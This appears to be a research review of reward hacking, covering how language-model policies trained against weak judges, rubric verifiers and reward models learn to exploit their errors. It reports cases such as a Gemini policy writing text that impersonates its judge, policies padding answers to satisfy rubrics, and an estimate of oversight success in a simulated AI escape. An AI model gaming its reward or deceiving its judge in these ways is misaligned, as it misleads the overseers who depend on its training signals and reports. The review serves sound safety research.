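
The only way to find out whether a policy will exploit a judge's errors is to train it against that judge. Researchers usually train on the weak judge's score alone, which is called the proxy reward. At regular intervals they also grade the same answers with an answer key or a much stronger model, and they plot both scores against training steps or KL distance. If both scores rise, the policy is improving, but if the weak judge's score keeps rising while the better grade stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the judge.

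Two further measurements help interpret the plot. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, shows whether wrong answers are becoming more convincing. A control run, which trains the same policy on correct grades, shows whether the policy could have learned at all. Without the control, flat accuracy might only mean that the policy was too small or the run too short.

### How true quality rises and then falls

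This design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2022. Collecting enough human comparisons to draw smooth curves would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

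The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let a and b be constants fitted to the data. The gain in gold score is then

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a measures how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the reinforcement learning gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the peak gain to 1.8.

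In the reinforcement learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, so the policy's gold score peaked later and higher. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

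The OpenAI team attributes the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once the answers are long enough. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, only half of any apparent gain would be real, but true quality would never decline.

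The amount of preference data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves, for an idealised model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed, that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true reward across answers, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so drifting further than that cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data would add only 2.3. The bound gives the point where gains must stop, but it does not describe the decline beyond it.

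### Two verifiers for the same rubrics

Many questions have no single correct answer, so developers now often train on rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain, with a weight for each criterion. The verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. They used two verifiers, each in separate but otherwise identical runs, and compared both with a panel of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

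With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward for the same answers improved much less and levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, the team took the criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 iterations earlier, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in the medical runs and from 63% to 75% in the science runs. When GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

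This share may rise because the policy is exploiting more of the verifier's errors, or because it has used up the genuine improvements and most of the new credits are false. An outside test, HealthBench, which uses medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, suggests that quality did fall for the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost 25% of its gain. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

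GPT-4o-mini is a weak verifier here only in comparison with GPT-OSS-120B. It is probably more capable than the 7-billion-parameter policy, although the team did not measure how well the policy could grade answers. The experiment therefore shows that a less accurate judge leads to more exploitation, but it does not test a judge weaker than its policy. Each configuration had only one training run.

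The better verifier did not solve the problem either. The panel compared the original model with the one given medical training against GPT-OSS-120B. It preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but the original model's on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. Answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The fault lay in the rubric, so even a perfectly accurate judge would have rewarded these answers.

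Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it gives those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

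### Convincing wrong answers from a capable judge

A judge can also fail when it is capable of doing better. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge on GSM8K. The model judged its own answers without a reference solution, and DPO then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning and made it answer in a short fixed format, which kept its accuracy near 20%.

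The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy fell from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge overrated answers no more than before. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training algorithm.

Part of the gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from how often the policy is wrong:

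acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

A judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones overstates a policy's accuracy by 71 points if the policy is right 20% of the time, but by only 6 points if it is right 90% of the time. A small gap between judged and true accuracy may therefore reflect the policy's accuracy more than the judge's, and the false-positive rate is the better measure for comparing experiments. Consistent with this, Zhou found gaps of about 9 to 13 points on GSM8K when the policy could reason at length.

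The judge in the main experiment got 93% of the test problems right when it solved them without seeing an answer, so it was not weaker than the policy in any ordinary sense. Yet after training it accepted 91% of the policy's wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the answer left the false-positive rate at 72% on a subset of 128 questions, but making it write down its own answer before using the policy's cut the rate to 1.2%. Zhou concludes that a judge looking at a finished answer tends to assess how plausible the answer looks.

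This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, so it helps the weakest supervisors least. In a test on programming tasks, where the judge picked the best of 16 programs, committing to an answer first made an 8-billion-parameter judge harder to fool. It made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, slightly easier to fool.

### The capability-gap account

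Researchers disagree about what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge. Some think it depends on how capable the judge is compared with the policy (the capability-gap account), and others on how often and how badly the judge errs, regardless of the policy (the judge-quality account). This matters for weak-to-strong supervision because, if the capability-gap account is right, the same judge could work well for one generation of models and fail with the next.

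Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give the best-known statement of the gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge scored 66.7% on competition-style maths problems. The policy started slightly below that score and soon overtook it.

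The reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted the answer. As the reward rose, the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to whether answers were correct, and the student's accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. A policy rewarded from the answer key reached 77.3%. At its peak, the student had recovered about 56% of the gap between the judge's own score and that 77.3%. The student outperformed its supervisor, but finding the peak required the answer key, and training past it lost part of the gain.

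Some of the policy's answers began to include commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

To counter this, Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to also act as a critic that argues against the solution before the judge decides. This kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer and raised peak accuracy to 74.7%. They report that this recovered 45% of the gap, measured from the 72.6% peak of the run without a critic. Measured from the judge's own score, the recovery is about 76%. The critic needed a word limit because in early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length.

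They also weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, and the policy then exploited it sooner. This fits both accounts, since weakening a judge lowers its quality and widens its gap with the policy. The claim that exploitation worsens precisely when the judge is the weaker model motivated the study, but the experiment cannot show this because no run used a judge stronger than the policy.

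Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, the system used in chess:

chance that the guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

An opponent rated 400 points higher leaves the guard a 9% chance. The team rated language models at four games and modelled each rating as a straight line in the model's general ability, between a floor where the model cannot play and a ceiling where more ability stops helping. The difference between the two players' ratings is then

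constant + (opponent's slope × opponent's ability) − (guard's slope × guard's ability)

This depends only on the gap in ability if both slopes are the same, and in the experiments they usually were not. In debates on a set of factual questions, more capable judges did better, but the debaters' ability made almost no difference, as the judge-quality account would predict. When one model (the attacker) hid a flaw in a program and another (the guard) had to find it, the attacker's ability mattered far more than the guard's. More capable attackers more often produced a working program, but they were not better at hiding flaws.

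For a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of intermediate supervisors, the paper estimates oversight success rates from 9.4% in a simulated AI escape to 51.7% in debate. The models were prompted, with no training against their overseers, so the ratings don't measure how well an overseer performs as a policy learns its weaknesses.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to distinguish between the two accounts. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first fine-tuned them on 2,000 GSM8K solutions, after which the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang paired each of eight judges, from four model families, with one or both policies, for 12 pairs in total.

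Each judge received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the final answer was right. The reward came from the relative probability of the two outputs. Wang trained the policies with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty.

Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that scored above this threshold before training and in steps 101–150, and accuracy on the held-out problems before training and at step 150.

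| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
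| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 54% → 91% | 61% → 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% → 99% | 61% → 46.5% |

The Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted 57% of the 0.5B policy's held-out answers before training and 91% at step 150, although accuracy had fallen. Average accuracy never rose more than 3.7 points above its starting value in any pairing. That is about one standard error for 200 problems, so small gains may have gone undetected.

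True quality hardly rose here, so there was no rise and fall like the one in the 2022 work. In control runs with correct answers as the reward, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, so its flat accuracy in the other runs is due to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its accuracy might have stayed flat with any reward, though the weakest judges did cause its collapse.

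Accuracy on the answers sampled during training did rise in 11 of the 12 pairings, which could be mistaken for learning. A policy that samples its next word makes many mistakes it would avoid by always choosing the most likely one (greedy decoding). Training made the sampled answers more like the greedy ones. After 50 steps against the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the 0.5B policy's sampled answers were 13 points more accurate, but its greedy answers had improved by only 0.4 points.

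The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary incorrect solutions, written fluently and confidently. In one that the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted, every step is correct until the last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

### Evidence on judge quality and the gap

Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the share of wrong answers a judge accepted, divided by the largest rise possible. For example, a rise from 27% to 86% is 59 of a possible 73 points, a depth of about 81%. Across the 12 pairings, judges with higher AUC were exploited less deeply (Spearman rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family that had judges of several sizes, the larger judge was also exploited less deeply. Size is a poor guide across families, however. Against the 0.5B policy, the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had depths of 37%, 67%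 and 85%.

Wang specified in advance two comparisons of how long judges last. The gap is the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, each converted to log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). It is 2.40 in the judge's favour for the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge, and 1.49 for the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge. On the gap account, the 3B judge should last at least as long as the 7B judge, but it lost half its room after about 26 steps, against 90 for the 7B judge. The other comparison went the same way, at about 19 steps against 37.

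These pairs are evidence against the gap account, but they differ in policy as well as judge. The policy in the faster pairing was also the less accurate one, so it produced more wrong answers for training to reinforce. Holding the judge fixed avoids part of this problem, but the results are mixed. The 1.5B policy exploited the 3B judge more slowly than the 0.5B policy did. Against the 7B judge, it reached half the room faster than the 0.5B policy but took about as long to reach 30%. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings cannot formally separate judge quality from the gap, for either speed or depth. The interval around −0.69 is also too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies.

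The experiment is also small. It covers one dataset, one judge prompt and one training recipe, with two to four runs for each pairing of policy and judge. The policies have at most 1.5 billion parameters and the judges at most 8 billion. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to fool than a judge in a developer's own training system.

Most importantly, Wang barely tested the case the gap account describes. Eleven pairings had a judge at least as large as the policy. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B with the 1.5B policy, and that judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, compared with 61% for the policy. It was fooled about as quickly as the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge, but the two judges came from different model families and both ended up accepting nearly everything.

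| Study | Judge compared with the policy | Trained against the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Reward models from far smaller to somewhat larger, trained on a 6B model's labels | Yes |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Probably stronger than the 7B policy, not measured | Yes |
| Zhou | Same model in the main experiment | Yes, with DPO |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker once the policy had overtaken it early in training | Yes |
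| Engels and colleagues | Weaker in many matches | No |
| Wang | At least as large in 11 pairings, about equally able in one | Yes |

Of the studies that trained a policy against a language model judge, only Kenton and colleagues clearly used a judge less capable than the policy at the task itself. They had only one policy, so they could not vary the capability gap without changing the judge.

The best evidence on the gap comes from studies that trained policies of different sizes against the same judge. In the 2022 experiments, larger and smaller policies over-optimised by about the same amount. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of false credits began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at both of these sizes and at the original one. Neither result suggests that a more capable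 policy exploits a given judge faster.

The 2022 team warned, however, that its models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that its formulas might not hold for models that were. The answers in which Gemini impersonated its judge are closer to that kind of manipulation than the arithmetic errors that fooled Wang's judges. The difference may be due to Gemini being a more capable policy. But Kenton and colleagues' judge also wrote out an assessment, which such text could influence, while Wang's judges answered with a single word.

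## Which of a verifier's errors reinforcement learning finds

In Wang's pairings, a judge's quality was linked to how deeply a policy exploits it. But a judge's overall quality does not show which of its errors the policy will exploit, because training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the policy sometimes produces it and the verifier rewards it. A judge might accept many strange answers if it saw them, but those errors do no harm if the policy never writes such answers.

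*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, concludes that the harm from these errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly delay learning, but wrong acceptances that the policy can trigger repeatedly make accuracy level off or collapse. The review calls the evidence strong in a narrow set of settings and thin outside them.

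### Predicting the first exploited error

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this condition into a number that a developer can calculate before training:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. Pattern A makes up 4% of them, and the judge accepts it 20% of the time. Pattern B makes up 0.3%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Pattern C makes up 1.2%, and the judge accepts it 80% of the time. The exposures are 2.0 rewarded answers per step for A, 0.7 for B and 2.5 for C, so the policy should exploit C first, even though it writes A more often and the judge accepts B more often.

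The team studied 14 answer patterns that contain no real solution, such as an unsupported claim to be correct. Earlier work had found that language model judges sometimes accept these. The team's judges had an easier job than Wang's because they saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The six judges that the team measured were 93% to 99% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers.

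In the audit, the team submitted every pattern to each judge as the answer to 471 maths problems and recorded how often the judge accepted it. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the policy for each difficulty level and counted the patterns in them.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of the 14 patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any pattern that a policy exploited first. In three control runs at these natural rates, the policy exploited none of the patterns within 300 steps.

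Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the rates artificially. They fine-tuned each of three starting policies on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of those answers with examples of each pattern. Each pattern had a different rate in each policy. Together, the patterns made up about a quarter of the examples, far more than any ordinary dataset would contain.

The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. The team counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted test answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next check. This happened in 12 runs. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. The last column gives each predictor's AUC over the 24 runs with the four main judges. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited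 one.

| Predictor | Named the first exploited pattern | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate for the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot distinguish patterns | 0.379 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that more accurate judges were, if anything, more likely to be exploited. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on over 60% of problems, and the less accurate one accepted them on 13% and 37%.

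The exposure level that separated exploited from unexploited runs, 1.92, was set without using three of the seven judges. It correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of those judges' nine runs. Exposure also correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all five of these runs where exploitation occurred, while the false-positive rate did so in three. One of these judges, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, accepted essentially a single pattern, on 85% of problems. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems, so the team did not train against it.

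Exposure also predicted the timing, with

step of first exploitation ≈ 280 / exposure

In six later runs, the team seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and recorded its predictions in advance. In one of these runs, the policy wrote the first pattern 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, giving an exposure of 3.3. The second pattern had rates of 0.6% and 90%, giving an exposure of 1.4. The first pattern took off at step 60, earlier than the predicted step 82. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take off in all six runs, and each takeoff came within the predicted range of steps but before the centre of that range.

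The prediction covers only the first exploited pattern. In three of these six runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Early in training, a pattern is scored mainly against ordinary answers, so the one that gains reward fastest becomes common first. Once it fills most of each group, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can score above average. Blocking a known error may therefore only shift the policy to another one. When the team added a rule that rejected the first exploited pattern, the policy exploited a different one, 10 or 20 steps later than without the rule.

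### Why exploitation began on hard problems

Every case of exploitation occurred on problems that the policy had originally solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easier problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread. The judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on the hard problems and about two-thirds on the easy ones. Because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, an accepted answer received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where most other answers in the group were also accepted.

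For an error to spread during training, answers that contain it must also receive more reward than the group average. If a judge accepts 26% of all answers and 30% of those with a given pattern, training barely reinforces the pattern. In one run with a blocked pattern, the pattern that exposure favoured had these rates and did not become more common. A less frequent pattern with a higher acceptance rate took over.

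The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two datasets, so they differed in more than difficulty. The finding still matters for weak supervision, because people will most want help with supervision on problems that even the strong model usually gets wrong.

The audit works because the 14 patterns are obviously not solutions. The wrong answers that fooled Wang's judges were ordinary solutions containing a mistake, so measuring how often a judge accepts them requires an answer key. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) applies a similar audit to the tests supplied with programming problems, which let wrong programs pass when they are incomplete. It predicts where the tests for each problem will reward wrong programs and checks the predictions against training in three model families.

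### Errors that leave the ranking intact

GRPO compares answers within a group, so an error that shifts all their scores by the same amount has no effect on training. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A verifier that scores them 0.6, 0.3 and 0 produces the same advantages as the correct scores, even though every score is wrong. If the verifier instead gets only the third score wrong and gives that answer a 1, training favours the worst of the three.

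*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested this distinction in a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. An access-control policy allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data involved. The model has to explain a given decision by citing the features that caused it. The program can work out which features mattered by checking all 124,416 possible combinations. An explanation loses points for missing a relevant feature and for citing an irrelevant one.

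The team trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against verifiers with seven kinds of deliberate flaw, while the exact program scored every explanation in parallel. They also audited the verifiers, measuring how often each scored the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average. They ran one audit before training and another after these training runs had finished. The audit figures below come from the second, which used cases like those in training. The model started with a true score of 0.731, and the table gives its true score on 96 held-out cases after training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

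| Verifier | Prefers the worse explanation | Average error in score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 45% | +0.16 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | +0.19 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks that no relevant feature is missing | 19% | +0.05 | 0.692 |
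| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 8% | −0.03 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 19% | −0.06 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 35% | −0.12 | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell related features apart | 4% | +0.02 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 7% | −0.08 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 9% | −0.07 | 0.865 |

The verifiers in the last three rows did little or no harm. The one with a missing rule scored the trained models far too low, at about 0.46 and 0.62 late in training, but it ranked explanations nearly correctly, and the models learned about as much as with exact scores. The language model judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, was probably more capable than the policy, and the team ran it only once, so its result is only weak evidence that weak judges do little harm.

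Among the verifiers that overrated explanations, the two that did not penalize irrelevant features did the most damage. The policy learned to cite almost every feature, and in one late example it cited eight when three had decided the outcome. The verifier that checked whether explanations cited enough features gave the final explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

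The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group received the full score, and the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

### Overrating and underrating

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their runs with a formula for damage, the shortfall in true score compared with exact training:

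damage ≈ k × chance of preferring the worse explanation × share of steps in which scores differed

The constant k was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first run of the verifier that checked for enough features, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. The paper's explanation for the gap between the constants is that the policy can move towards an overrated answer, whereas underrating good answers mainly wastes the training signal. The paper also cites a contrary result, in which random false rejections on GSM8K did more damage than random false acceptances.

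The team fitted the formula after the runs had finished, and its constants did not carry over when they repeated the experiment in different software, with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. The verifier that checked for enough features again did damage in all ten comparisons, but the damage was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. Neither the size of the trained component nor the numerical precision explained the difference. Overrating again did more damage than underrating, by a ratio of 3.2, but the interval of 1.0 to 10.5 is too wide to show how much more. The audit was therefore useful for ranking verifiers by risk, but it cannot forecast how much a given flaw will reduce accuracy.

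### When a rising score means falling accuracy

A policy can exploit a verifier more and still become more accurate, provided its genuine improvement is faster. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out where the balance tips (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Then

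correctness = p × (1 − q)

and correctness falls whenever

p × growth of q > (1 − q) × growth of p

The left side is what the policy loses as wrong answers make up a larger share of the accepted answers, and the right side is what it gains as the verifier accepts more answers overall.

Suppose training raises p from 0.70 to 0.80 and q from 0.10 to 0.25. The loss in correctness from the higher q is about 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105, and the gain from the higher p is about 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090. Correctness therefore falls from 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 to 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, while the training reward, which equals p, rises by ten points. If p had reached 0.90 with the same rise in q, correctness would have improved to 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675.

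What makes q grow is less obvious, because a verifier with only two verdicts gives correct and wrongly accepted answers the same reward. The tilting formula predicts that their ratio stays fixed, so that the policy merely inherits its starting share of accepted errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, one in which reinforcement learning inherits exploitation from the starting model and another in which it amplifies it. Moya and colleagues show how amplification can arise without any difference in reward. In their simplest example, a policy has one correct answer, one wrong but accepted answer and one rejected answer, and follows the reward gradient with no KL penalty. Then

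growth of ln(accepted wrong / correct) = (1 − p) × (share of accepted wrong answers − share of correct answers)

Gradient training favors whichever rewarded answer is already more common. If 30% of answers are correct and 10% are errors the verifier accepts, training widens the correct answer's lead, and if the two figures are reversed, it widens the error's lead.

A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning on one question also changes its answers to others. Moya and colleagues' general condition includes a term for this effect. Exploitation grows faster if the parameter change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. If that change instead favours correct answers over accepted errors, q can fall. *Wrong the Same Way* likewise finds that sharing parameters can suppress or amplify exploitation. It reports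 that two corrections to a verifier that each removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart over ten runs.

In Moya and colleagues' small simulations, the change in correctness depended on the starting share, q. When q started at 0.1, both reward and correctness rose. When it started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when it started at 0.5, correctness fell from the beginning.

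They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to convert six digits into twelve by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and earlier fine-tuning had taught the model both to solve the problem and to copy the hint. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong answers already made up 56% of the accepted ones before GRPO, so the experiment shows how far amplification can go under favourable conditions, but not how often such conditions occur.

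The training record alone cannot reliably show that a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Moya and colleagues compare two cases, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so the policy trains the same way and the records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore reach the same conclusion in both cases. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as correct labels for some answers or knowledge of the task that rules out one case.

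### What a more capable policy might find

Each new kind of wrong answer that a more capable policy can write has its own exposure. A single pattern that the judge often accepts is enough for exploitation, since the first to spread tends to displace the others. Longer runs also give rare patterns more time to spread. If Lyu and colleagues' timing formula held far outside the range they tested, a pattern that the policy wrote at its natural rate of 19 in 174,760, and that the judge always accepted, would lead to exploitation after roughly 11,000 steps, or sooner with larger batches.

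Greater ability also has the opposite effect, because a policy that solves more problems has fewer groups in which an accepted error stands out. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the training problems get harder as the policy improves.

None of the three main studies tested this. Lyu and colleagues used a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy and warn that larger policies may find patterns their detectors would miss. Moya and colleagues' only language model had 0.5 billion parameters. Arunkumar and colleagues tried to include an 8-billion-parameter model, but it did not fit on their hardware.

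Their work with Phi-3.5-mini suggests that exploitation requires some competence. After brief fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the flawed verifier lowered the model's score by a negligible 0.017. Longer fine-tuning raised the score the model reached under exact rewards from 0.672 to 0.764, and the flawed verifier then lowered it by 0.087. More fine-tuning did not increase the damage for Qwen3-4B, so there seems to be a threshold of competence that a policy has to reach before it can exploit the flaw.

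Mahmoud and colleagues ran the closest test so far of the effect of policy size, and found similar exploitation at three sizes. Their measure pools all kinds of error, so the larger policies could have found different errors from the smaller ones and still produced a similar figure.

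## Weak verifiers that guide a stronger model's search

A weak supervisor can also help a stronger model without training it. The strong model writes several answers, or several versions of the next step, and the supervisor chooses among them. The supervisor only has to recognise good work, even if it couldn't produce that work itself.

### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest method is best-of-N selection, in which the verifier picks one of N complete answers. Beam search intervenes earlier. It uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe the usual procedure:

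1. Start with a set (the beam) that contains only the question.
2. For each partial solution in the beam, have the strong model write several versions of the next step.
3. Score every extended solution with the process reward model.
4. Keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, discard the rest and return to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the strong model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then solves the whole problem 8% of the time. If it writes four full solutions and a perfect verifier picks among them (best-of-4), the success rate rises to 28%. If the verifier instead picks from four versions of each step, the success rate is 88%, for about the same amount of generated text.

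*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test of process reward models, used them only to rank complete solutions. The solver and the reward model were both fine-tuned from GPT-4, so the verifier was not weaker than the model it guided. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the reward model was trained to predict these labels. A solution's score was the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct. This slightly penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 97% each score 0.74, while twenty steps score only 0.67 even at 98% each.

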